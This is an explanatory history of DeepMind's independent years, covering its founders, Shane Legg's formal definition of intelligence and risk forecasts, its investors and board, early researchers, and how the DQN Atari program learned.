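# DeepMind's founding and independent years, 2010–2014

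## Who founded DeepMind, and what did they want to do?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind Technologies in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. The company stayed independent for a little over three years, until Google bought it in January 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with another of its laboratories, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, which now develops the Gemini models. In 2010 few researchers took AGI seriously as a goal, and even fewer thought about what might go wrong if somebody built it. Legg had written about both AGI and its dangers before the company existed.

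### The three founders

Hassabis, a Londoner, turned 34 in the summer of 2010 and had already worked in video games and neuroscience. He learnt chess at four, reached master standard at thirteen and bought his first computer with his chess winnings. At seventeen he was co-designer and lead programmer of *Theme Park*, a 1994 simulation game that sold several million copies. He took a computer science degree at Cambridge, worked briefly for another games company and set up his own studio, Elixir, in 1998. Its first game, *Republic: The Revolution*, was meant to simulate an entire fictional country. Elixir delayed it, cut it down and released it to lukewarm reviews, and the studio closed in 2005.

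Hassabis then went to University College London for a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, which he finished in 2009. He was looking for ideas in the brain that might lead to new AI algorithms. His best-known study showed that patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus also could not imagine themselves in new experiences. Hassabis concluded that remembering and imagining both depend on constructing a scene in the mind, and later extended this into an account of how people plan. He was chief executive of DeepMind, and then of Google DeepMind, until 5 August 2026, when he became the unit's chairman and chief scientist of Google's parent, Alphabet, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

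Legg, a New Zealander, trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer. According to TIME, he read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in those years and came to think that human-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to return to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland. His supervisor was Marcus Hutter, a theorist who had devised a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. By 2009 Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, where Hassabis also held a fellowship. He is now Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

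Suleyman came from outside research. In 2001, as a teenager, he helped set up the Muslim Youth Helpline, a telephone counselling service, and at nineteen he dropped out of Oxford, where he was studying philosophy and theology. He worked on human rights policy for Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London, and later started Reos Partners, a consultancy that applies methods from conflict resolution to social problems. Its clients included the United Nations and the Dutch government. TIME describes him as Hassabis's childhood friend. He knew Hassabis through Hassabis's younger brother, who was his best friend, and he and Hassabis used to discuss how they might do some good in the world. As Microsoft's AI chief, Suleyman now argues against giving AI systems rights, the subject of CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings* (2026).

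### Why the aim was unfashionable

The term AGI was fairly new, though the ambition was much older. The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997. TIME reports that Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and popularised it with his former boss, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

Legg tells the history of the field in the closing chapter of his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). The pioneers of the 1960s had early successes and promised more. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. A run of public failures followed, and funders cut their grants. Expert systems, programs built on rules taken from human specialists, brought a short revival in the early 1980s but then disappointed too. Many researchers stopped using the label "artificial intelligence" and stressed how practical and limited their work was. Results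 improved from the 1990s onward, but researchers stayed cautious. Legg wrote that superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, was "almost taboo" among researchers, and that most doubted they would see a truly intelligent machine in their lifetimes.

Legg had a reason to portray the field as timid, since his thesis urged it to be bolder, but his later experience supports that view. He told TIME in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in machine learning, had both thought his forecast "pretty crazy". They changed their minds that year.

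### Legg's definition of intelligence

Researchers who wanted to build an intelligent machine also needed to know what would count as one. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) began by complaining that nobody really knows what intelligence is, especially in systems very unlike humans. They collected informal definitions from experts, identified what these had in common, and expressed it mathematically. In words, they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

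The formal version treats an agent as anything that chooses actions, and an environment as anything that responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. A chess opponent is an environment in this sense, and so is a maze or a stock market. The intelligence of an agent π is then

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)**, with the sum running over every computable environment μ.

V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves that weight. The weight is about one in a thousand for an environment with a ten-bit program and about one in a million for an environment with a twenty-bit program.

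A chess program scores poorly on this measure however well it plays, because it earns reward in very few environments. An agent scores well by coping with very many environments, starting with the simplest. Legg concluded that anyone trying to breed intelligent programs by artificial evolution should test them first on trivial problems of pattern recognition and interaction, add harder problems slowly, and keep checking that the programs can still solve the easy ones.

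AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and picks the actions with the best expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it needs infinite computing power. Υ can't be computed exactly either, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. K also depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and a contrived choice of language can give an unintelligent agent a high score. Engineers therefore could not apply the formula directly, but it gave Legg a precise sense in which one machine could be more intelligent than another, with no reference to humans and no ceiling at the human level.

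The formula also doesn't distinguish good goals from harmful ones. Reward is whatever the environment supplies, so an agent scores just as high for pursuing a harmful goal efficiently. Legg did not present this as a flaw, but it underlies his worry about such machines.

### The dangers of superintelligence

In the thesis, Legg first argued from physics that if the brain is a machine, it is very unlikely to be the best one possible. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time could draw 10 megawatts. A microchip's wires were some 20 times thinner than axons, the fibres along which nerve cells send their signals. They also carried signals 4 million times faster and operated at 20 million times the frequency.

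He was not certain that people could build a better one. He considered scaling AIXI down to something practical, simulating the brain, and artificial evolution, and claimed only that it was "not obvious that they will all fail". By a crude estimate, the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, ten times what the fastest computer of 2008 could perform. Even if that estimate was a hundred times too low, he expected sufficient hardware within ten years.

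He then borrowed an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good had made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual tasks could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Legg added that humans dominate the earth because of their intelligence, so it is hard to picture what would happen if something else were much more intelligent. The result might be great wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He also said that ethical debate is slow. Societies took centuries to argue over principles that now look obvious, so waiting until intelligent machines seem close would mean starting too late.

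The argument is fairly strong because it is modest, needing only a small probability and very large stakes. But Legg did not explain how a superintelligent machine would come to do harm, and he did not write in that chapter that it might kill everyone. He pointed readers to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American organisation, and its research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky for work on safety, but noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. He listed Peter Thiel, who would become DeepMind's first large investor, among the speakers at the institute's 2007 conference.

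### From a lecture to a company

Legg also presented these ideas in public. According to Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book *The Infinity Machine*, one of Legg's 2009 lectures, on the dangers of superintelligence, drew Hassabis to him. Legg gave at least one such talk that year, a free two-hour session at Birkbeck College, London, on 31 October, under the auspices of the UK Transhumanist Association. The Lecture List's notice, *Machine super intelligence*, describes a programme that was mostly theory, covering what intelligence is, how to formalise it, AIXI and a computable approximation of it, and what AI designers can learn from the brain. Only the last item, on whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea, touched on danger. Hassabis may have heard a different lecture, since the two men worked in the same research unit and Legg had other chances to speak.

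Legg and Hassabis complemented each other. Legg had a theory of general intelligence that no computer could run, while Hassabis had managed teams of programmers and studied the human brain, the only system known to have general intelligence. With Suleyman, they settled on the mission that people usually quote as "solve intelligence" and then use it "to solve everything else".

A 2023 TIME profile dates that slogan to the company's founding in 2010, but a profile written so much later is weak evidence for the words the founders used at the time. The evidence for the aim behind the slogan is better, at least in Legg's case, because his thesis and the Birkbeck notice both predate the company.

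The founders described their goal differently to different audiences. They looked for their first investor at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on machine superintelligence, where they didn't have to defend the idea. Legg was deliberately blunt with job applicants. He told TIME that he would talk about how soon AGI might arrive and what it might do, to "see how they react to it", because many people found such talk "completely bonkers" and he wanted colleagues who could tolerate it. The company also described its plan in more technical terms, as combining findings from neuroscience with machine learning and better hardware to produce general-purpose learning algorithms. That description didn't mention solving everything, and a cautious academic could accept it without agreeing with Legg about when AGI would arrive.

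DeepMind was incorporated on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited, which looks like the name of a ready-made shell company. It took the name DeepMind Technologies on 15 November.

### Legg's forecasts of 2011

The following year Legg estimated when human-level AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, in an interview for LessWrong, a blogging site whose readers discussed risks from AI. Assuming no global catastrophe, he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Asked about human extinction as a result of badly made AI, he said that extinction would probably happen eventually. He put the chance of it happening within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind.

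The range from 5% to 50% is so wide that it is more an admission of ignorance than a forecast. Even 5% is startling from someone who had just helped found a company to build human-level AI. Legg was less worried about prolonged human suffering, which he thought unlikely because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently. He also didn't expect the first human-level machine to improve itself into a superintelligence unaided. He thought it more likely that the humans who understood the machine would scale it up first, and that self-improvement would follow at a speed he declined to guess.

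On 31 December 2011 Legg wrote that he was leaving his forecast unchanged, but the version he described differs slightly from the one in the interview. It was a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail towards later years) with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. Counting from the end of 2011, a curve of that shape reaches 90% by about 2036, well before the 2050 he gave in the interview, though the midpoint is almost the same. Legg has kept to that midpoint since. He told TIME in 2023 that he had yet to change his mind, and Constantin reports that in September 2026 Legg considered it premature to declare that AGI had arrived.

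The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before trying to build AGI. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He asked how anyone could make a human-level machine safe when nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how such a machine would work. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but said any abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

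A reader of the site objected that understanding AGI and trying to build it are different activities. The reader argued that researchers could map out a space of possible designs, verify that it is safe, and only then explore inside it. Legg's career partly supports the objection. He had spent five years proving things about agents that nobody could build. In his thesis he mentioned a doctoral student who was examining whether AIXI theory could help with safety, but he also warned against waiting.

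The same thesis shows where the objection is weak. Attempts to turn AIXI into working programs had produced, in Legg's words, "a mere shadow" of the original, and he could not tell which of several different routes would lead to AGI. A safety proof for one kind of design is little help if AGI comes from another. Legg was probably right that safety research needs real systems to work on. But that is a reason to build and study weak systems, not to press on to a human-level machine and expect the safety work to keep pace. A company that existed to build AGI had a strong incentive to blur this distinction.

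### One team

Legg said in the interview that awareness of the risk was too low, but that more awareness could backfire. He worried that by the time mainstream researchers became concerned, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

Hassabis hoped to avoid a race by having a single team build AGI safely. His model was the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that gathered leading physicists to build the atomic bomb. Competing developers lose ground whenever they stop to test a system, but a team far ahead of everyone else can stop without losing its lead and can keep a dangerous result secret.

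All of this depends on the lead, and Legg's thesis gave reasons to doubt that any lead would last. He expected that after the first credible demonstration of general intelligence, somebody would "for sure" soon build a much larger and more powerful machine. He also described groups in Switzerland and California that were already simulating parts of the brain on supercomputers, partly in the hope of finding algorithms for AI. The precedent of the atomic bomb was also discouraging, since the Soviet Union tested one four years after the Americans did. A small private company could not stop others from trying, but it could start early, hire well and, when it sold, ask the buyer for a review board to oversee the technology. By September 2026, the race Legg had feared was far enough along that Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, was calling on the industry to slow its releases,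 a proposal Legg described as "worth considering".

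## Who paid for DeepMind, and how much of it did they own?

DeepMind sold new shares to investors in three main rounds, series A, B and C, between early 2011 and 2013. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, supplied most of the money in the first round. It was the largest shareholder when Google bought the company, with 27.4% of the shares, while Hassabis had 20.9%. The two best-known investors who feared AI, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, together owned about 4%.

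### The meeting with Thiel

Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, some weeks before DeepMind legally existed. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and the lecture was a pretext for getting a minute with Thiel, who funded the conference. In the talk, he argued that AI researchers should copy the brain's general methods of processing information, rather than write out the rules of thought by hand or reproduce the brain's wiring. His opening slide showed the DeepMind logo in public for the first time.

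Thiel, who became DeepMind's first large investor, was a promising person to ask. At the previous year's Summit he had said that his biggest fear about the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence that gave the conference its name, was that it would take too long. Legg worried about extinction, but Thiel thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the safety researcher whom Legg had cited in his thesis, introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel. According to *Book Review*, a 2026 review of Mallaby's book on the blog Millicosm, Legg had first taken Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Hassabis had found out that Thiel played chess, so instead of opening with a business pitch, he asked why the game works so well. He suggested that the reason was the tension between the knight and the bishop, which are worth about the same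 but move in completely different ways. Thiel was interested enough to invite the founders back to make a proper pitch.

Thiel's main objection was to London. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reports that Hassabis said in 2017 that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and thought of Silicon Valley's power as "sort of mythical". Thiel wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley, but the founders persuaded him that they had good reasons to stay. At least one of those reasons proved sound, since many of DeepMind's early recruits came from Europe, where Google and Facebook were hiring less aggressively.

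DeepMind raised £2m in what must have been its series A round, and £1.4m of that came from Thiel's side. Hodson gives these figures as if they covered all the money the company raised, but DeepMind went on issuing shares for almost three more years. The round probably closed around 23 February 2011, when Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund who had co-founded PayPal with Thiel, joined the board.

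### Jaan Tallinn and series B

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, invested in DeepMind through his fund, which bought shares in series B and series C and ended up with about 1% of the company. He took no part in series A, though he is often named alongside Thiel as one of the original backers, a mistake he has corrected himself.

The official record fits his account. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* dates his appointment as a director to 23 December 2011. The Companies House filing list shows that DeepMind issued new shares five days later and again on 24 February 2012. These shares were most likely series B. The list doesn't include the sum raised or the buyers' names.

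DeepMind's annual returns for 2011 and 2012 show different ownership because series B took place between them. An annual return is a yearly filing that lists a company's directors and shareholders on a given date. The 2011 return describes DeepMind on 23 September 2011, and the 2012 return describes it a year later. Tallinn's fund can appear only in the second. Shareholders who neither bought nor sold shares between those dates kept the same number but owned a smaller part of the company. For example, if a founder has 300 of a company's 1,000 shares and the company issues another 200 to somebody else, the founder's stake falls from 30% to 25%.

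Tallinn invested because he was worried about advanced AI, which he had come to see as a threat to human survival after reading Yudkowsky's work. He has said that he invested in AI companies so that people inside them would listen to him, and to take the place of investors who do not care about safety.

### Elon Musk

Musk invested for a reason similar to Tallinn's. Walter Isaacson writes in his 2023 biography *Elon Musk* that Hassabis and Musk met in 2012 and discussed what might destroy humanity. Musk wanted a colony on Mars as insurance. Hassabis added superintelligent machines to the dangers, and Musk then put $5m into DeepMind to monitor the company. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not for a financial return.

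Other reports of the sum differ widely, but the number of shares is better documented. Pulse, which took its figures from an annual return, found 505,051 shares in the name of the Elon Musk Revocable Trust. $5m buys exactly that number at $9.90 a share, a price that would value all the shares that existed at the time of the sale at about $162m. The match supports Isaacson's figure but doesn't prove it, because £1m buys the same number at £1.98 a share.

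### Series C and Horizons Ventures

By late 2012 DeepMind needed far more money than it had raised. That year AlexNet, an image-recognition program from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, showed how well neural networks could work. Large companies began competing for the few people who knew how to build them, and salaries rose.

Founders Fund was the obvious investor to lead the next round, but it declined. A lead investor negotiates the price and usually puts in a large part of the money, and others then join on the same terms. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, reports that Thiel had liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that he now thought it too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer understands the complaint about price but calls the complaint about being mainstream "bizarre" for 2012. It would be bizarre if Thiel meant AGI, which most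 researchers still dismissed, but it makes more sense if he meant neural networks, which had just become fashionable.

A refusal like this also puts off other investors, because the existing backer knows the company better than they do. DeepMind reportedly hoped to raise about $65m and closed the round at just over $25m. Horizons Ventures, where Solina Chau invested the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing's money, reportedly put in $13.6m and Founders Fund $9.2m, which leaves a little over $2m from everyone else. These sums are much less certain than the share counts, because they don't come from the company's filings.

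If they are right, Thiel's firm refused to lead the round but still took more than a third of it, and the LessWrong review's claim that Thiel "abandoned further investment" is too strong. The size of the firm's final stake makes this plausible, since a fund that had bought nothing after series A would have struggled to keep more than a quarter of the company through two further rounds.

Chau seems to have invested for commercial reasons, and there is no sign that fear of AI played any part. Her firm, Horizons, had already invested in Facebook and in Siri, the voice assistant that Apple later bought. Based on the reported figures, Horizons may have put more cash into DeepMind than Founders Fund did, though Founders Fund had bought its first shares at a much lower price.

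DeepMind issued shares on 28 March, 16 April, 14 June and 2 December 2013, according to Companies House. The spring and summer issues were probably part of Series C, though some of the shares may have gone to employees exercising options.

Accounts of the company's finances after this round conflict. Hodson writes that Hassabis did not need to sell, because DeepMind had "plenty of cash on hand" and a plan to pay for research by designing games. Both reviews of Mallaby's book describe a company under strain. According to the Millicosm review, Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California and hated it. Both accounts could be true, because a company of fewer than a hundred people could live on $25m for a while but could not have grown much. In 2015, under Google, DeepMind's payroll and related costs alone came to £44.3m, between two and three times the amount raised in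 series C.

### The smaller shareholders

Scott Banister, an American entrepreneur and early backer of PayPal, also held shares, and Hinton held 13,126. Hinton's stake was tiny, but by the time of the sale he was working part-time for Google, the buyer.

Banister, Thiel, Nosek and Musk knew one another through PayPal. After Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel, they could reach a circle of rich people who were used to investing together. This was an efficient way to raise money from London, but it left the company exposed when the circle's most important member lost interest.

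### Who controlled the board

In 2017 a DeepMind spokesperson told the press that "the founders always held a board majority". The dates at Companies House contradict this, at least by a count of heads:

| Period | Directors | Founders on the board |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2010 to 23 February 2011 | Hassabis | 1 of 1 |
| 23 February to 23 December 2011 | Hassabis, Nosek, David Gammon | 1 of 3 |
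| 23 December 2011 to 11 June 2013 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Nosek, Tallinn | 3 of 5 |
| 11 June 2013 to 24 January 2014 | The same five and Bart Swanson | 3 of 6 |

For ten months of 2011, Hassabis was the only founder on a board of three. Suleyman was company secretary, an administrative post without a vote, and Legg had no formal position on the board. The founders gained a majority on 23 December 2011, when Gammon left and Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn joined. They lost it in June 2013, when Swanson, an American executive who advised Horizons Ventures, joined the board. He was appointed three days before one of that year's share issues, so the seat was probably one of the terms of the series C investment.

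The spokesperson may have meant voting power. A British company's articles of association, its internal rulebook, can give some directors more than one vote or give the chair a casting vote. Investors can also promise by contract not to oppose the founders on certain matters. Without any such arrangement, the three founders could block a decision but not force one through during the company's last seven months of independence.

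### What each stake was worth

Pulse gives a total of 16,406,358 shares at the time of the sale. Each holder's percentage is their shares divided by that total, and the rough value of their stake is that percentage of the sale price. The table uses a price of $650m, the highest commonly used figure. At $600m, which Pulse and Hodson use, every value would be about 8% lower.

| Holder | Shares | Stake | Value at $650m |
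|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $178m |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $136m |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $34m |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $29m |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $20m |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.5m |
| Everyone else | 6,358,011 | 38.8% | $252m |

Thiel's Founders Fund owned more shares than any one of the three founders, but fewer than the founders' combined 5,039,683 shares, or 30.7%. Pulse writes that the fund owned more than "all three", which is true only of each founder individually. Hassabis owned more than twice as much as Suleyman and Legg combined.

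Hodson reports that Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000% return, which is roughly £70m on £1.4m. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* puts the price at £400m. The whole Founders Fund stake was worth about £109m at that price. The difference is what one would expect if the fund had bought some of its shares later at higher prices, and its return on those was certainly much lower.

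The values in the table are approximate. Employees and founders may have held options, which would have increased the number of shares and reduced everyone's percentage. The last annual return before the sale describes the company on 23 September 2013, so if Pulse relied on that return, its total leaves out the shares issued that December. Investors may also have held a class of share that entitled them to their money back before anyone else was paid. DeepMind changed the rights attached to some of its shares in December 2013, weeks before the sale, but the filing list does not describe the change. Ordinary repayment rights would not have changed the values much, because series A and series C together raised less than $30m, under 5% of the price, and even a large series B would leave most of the proceeds to be divided by shareholding.

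### Did worried investors help to start a race?

Tallinn invested in DeepMind although he feared what it was trying to build. He wanted to displace careless investors and to gain a voice in the company, and these two reasons should be assessed separately.

A worried investor can displace an indifferent one only when a company has more willing investors than it needs. In that case, the worried investor's money leaves the company no richer than it would otherwise have been. DeepMind was rarely in that position. It had trouble finding a lead investor in 2013 and apparently raised well under half of what it wanted. When a round falls short, every extra dollar lets the company do more, whatever the investor's motives. Tallinn's money therefore probably added to DeepMind's resources, though it can't have added much, since he held only about 1% of the shares.

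There is a stronger case that Tallinn had a voice in the company. He had a seat on a board of five or six, which is a lot of access for such a small stake. He held it for the two years in which DeepMind produced its first important results and negotiated its sale. It is harder to establish what he did with the seat. DeepMind did demand safety oversight from Google, but according to the LessWrong review, Suleyman was the most eager of the company's leaders to press for it. With Legg and Suleyman on the board, the subject would have come up even without Tallinn.

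Musk's investment turned out worse by his own standards. He bought shares to keep watch on a dangerous technology, then boasted about them to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. According to both reviews of Mallaby's book, this helped draw Google's attention to DeepMind. Musk failed to stop the sale that followed. His stake had given him a close view of how fast the field was moving, and he responded in 2015 by helping to found OpenAI as a rival.

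People who think safety-minded funders started the race can also point to the Summit. Yudkowsky's institute ran the conference, and he made the introduction that led to DeepMind's first £1.4m. The introduction mattered far more than Tallinn's 1%, because DeepMind had very few other people to ask for money in 2010. Without the introduction, DeepMind might have started later or smaller, or not at all.

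There might still have been a race without DeepMind. AlexNet was developed independently of it and led large companies to bid for the same researchers. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced, and argues that much of the book's own evidence points to the choices of particular people, above all Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's other best-known founder. The reviewer's argument is stronger when applied to the race to build AGI. Commercial competition over image recognition was coming anyway, but in 2010 hardly anyone was trying to build a general intelligence, and the worried people at the Summit helped fund one of the few serious attempts.

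The investors got little lasting control in return. Their influence as shareholders ended when they sold their shares, and on 24 January 2014 Tallinn left the board, along with Nosek, Swanson and all three founders.

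## Whom did DeepMind hire, and what did it build?

DeepMind sold no product in its independent years, so its investors were funding researchers and whatever they might discover. By the sale in January 2014, the company had between 50 and 75 employees. Its main result was the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. DQN beat a human expert at three of the seven games they tried and fell far short at three others.

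### The early researchers

Legg's old institute in Lugano was an early source of recruits. Daan Wierstra came from Jürgen Schmidhuber's research group there. *Google acquires the AI company DeepMind*, a notice from SUPSI, one of the institute's two parent universities, calls him "the fourth member of DeepMind". Alex Graves and Tom Schaul had belonged to the same group, according to USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars*.

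Graves worked on recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence such as speech or handwriting one step at a time. He had been a postdoctoral researcher under Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, according to DeepAI's *Alex Graves*. According to his CV (Schaul, 2014), Schaul joined DeepMind in 2013 after two years in New York with Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom Facebook later tried to hire away, also came from New York University. His doctorate was on object recognition, according to Business Insider's *The 21 smartest AI scientists working at Google DeepMind*. He had co-written Torch7, a machine-learning library, as the researcher Mikio Braun noted in *What is going on with DeepMind and Google?* (2014). Volodymyr Mnih had written his Toronto thesis on teaching neural networks to label aerial photographs.

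Two others specialized in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error with a numerical reward. Martin Riedmiller was a professor at Freiburg who had given a talk in 2010 on steering slot cars using only a video feed of the track. David Silver had known Hassabis since Cambridge. According to the Millicosm *Book review*, he spent sleepless nights at Elixir preparing demonstrations of *Republic* and left burnt out. He joined DeepMind full-time only in 2013 and left in January 2026 to start his own company, as Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026).

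The Atari project brought these specialisms together. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) combined image recognition with reinforcement learning. Its seven authors, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu, Silver, Graves, Ioannis Antonoglou, Wierstra and Riedmiller, all gave DeepMind email addresses. According to the Millicosm review, Silver arrived to finish a project that had stalled after a few easy games. That may overstate his part, since the Royal Society's *Professor David Silver FRS* describes him as co-leading the work, and the paper's first author, usually the person who did most of it, is Mnih.

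### Recruiting without a product

Few academics knew much about the company. Braun had heard of it only because somebody asked him what it was doing, since it "seemed to have a lot of money". Large companies wanted to hire the same people and could offer them more computing power. Peter Norvig of Google told MIT Technology Review that his company had attracted Hinton by offering to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's".

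DeepMind could not match that. Braun thought it attracted researchers by offering them interesting problems to work on without a university's bureaucracy. He had seen other companies recruit this way, including WhizBang! Labs in the late 1990s and BIOwulf a few years later. Their researchers took the promise literally and neglected the business, and such companies tended to close within a few years. Braun suspected that DeepMind would have closed too, but he wasn't sure, because its founders were clearly good at selling their idea.

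The founders' personal connections probably mattered as much. Legg could recruit from his old research group and Hassabis from his old games studio, and people who had worked with either man had more reason than others to trust an obscure company.

DeepMind had 50 to 75 employees, according to an Ars Technica report on the sale quoted in Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority*. They included 30 people with doctorates in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Braun put the number of experts at 50, which looks more like the whole staff. Even 30 was a lot, given Braun's guess that only a few hundred people in the world had mastered the technology at this level.

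### The auction for Hinton's company

In December 2012 DeepMind tried to hire the three most sought-after people in the field: Hinton and the students who had built AlexNet with him, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Baidu, the Chinese search company, offered $12m to hire them for a few years. Hinton guessed that companies would pay more for a business than for three employees, so he set up a company called DNNresearch and auctioned it.

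*The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) identifies the four bidders as Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. Hinton ran the auction by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, where he was attending NIPS, the field's main yearly conference. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise it by at least $1m. DeepMind offered its own shares instead of cash and soon dropped out. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44m and chose Google. The University of Toronto made the sale public the following March in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013).

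The price was well above the $25m or so that DeepMind reportedly raised in its series C round the next year, so the company could not realistically have paid in cash. Its shares were a speculative investment because it had no revenue. But DeepMind still benefited from the Toronto group's work, because Mnih and Graves had both been at the university and DQN used image-processing code from the AlexNet project.

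### What DeepMind said it would sell

DeepMind had at least a nominal commercial plan. MrWeb, a news site for the market research industry, reported when Google bought the company that it was building learning algorithms for e-commerce and games development. Games were a natural choice for Hassabis. In e-commerce, a program that learns from rewards could in principle choose which products to show a shopper, with each purchase as the reward. Neither product had reached the market by the time of the sale. Companies House now classifies DeepMind's business as research and experimental development, which also describes its work before the sale.

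DeepMind's accounts from these years show little about its spending. For the fifteen months to December 2012, and again for 2013, it filed unaudited abbreviated accounts, a short form available to small companies, which omit the profit and loss account and don't break down spending on salaries or computers. The company had raised $50m, according to a report by the news site Recode that Braun cites, which puts a rough ceiling on its spending. It probably spent much less than that in three years, if Hodson is right that it still had plenty of cash.

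### How DQN learned

Few researchers in 2013 would have expected this combination to work. In the 1990s a neural network called TD-Gammon had learned on its own to play backgammon at a superhuman level, but attempts to repeat the success with chess, Go and draughts went badly. Theorists then showed that with this kind of learning, the network's estimates could grow without limit. Most researchers turned to simpler mathematical models, for which people had to decide in advance what the program should look for on the screen.

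DQN started from the raw Atari 2600 screen, which is 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Mnih and colleagues turned each frame grey, shrank it and cropped it to a square of 84 by 84 pixels. A single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so they stacked the last four. The resulting 28,224 numbers went into a convolutional network, the type used in AlexNet, which scans an image for small patterns and combines them into larger ones. DQN's network had roughly 680,000 adjustable weights, about a hundredth of AlexNet's total.

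The network output one number for each joystick action available in the game, and games had between 4 and 18 actions. Each number, written Q(s, a), is an estimate of the total future reward the program will collect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones, by an amount that depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, a point 100 decisions away is worth about 37% of a point now. To play, the program picks the action with the highest number.

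At the start these estimates are worthless, and nobody supplies the right answers. The program improves them by comparing each estimate with a slightly better-informed one. After it takes an action, it receives a reward r and a new situation s′, and it computes the target

**y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)**, where the maximum runs over every action a′ available in s′.

Suppose the program moves the bat in *Breakout* and hits a brick, earning a reward of 1. Its highest estimate for the new situation is 5, and γ is 0.99, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the program's estimate for that move was 4, it was too low by 1.95. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights slightly to shrink this gap. Closing a tenth of it would raise the estimate to about 4.2. When the game ends, the target is just the reward because there is no next situation.

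The 5 in this example is an estimate and may be wrong, but the reward of 1 is real. Over millions of updates, information about real rewards spreads backwards from the moment of scoring to the moves that led to it. Mnih and colleagues found signs of this in *Seaquest*, a submarine game. The predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the program's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back once the enemy was gone.

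To keep training stable, DeepMind used experience replay, a technique from 1993. The program stored its last million frames of experience and, at each update, learned from 32 moments drawn from them at random. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the network learns very little new from seeing them in order. Learning in order can also trap the program in one behaviour. If moving left currently seems best, the program goes left and gathers experience almost entirely from the left side of the screen. Random draws mix old behaviour with new, and the program can learn from each experience several times.

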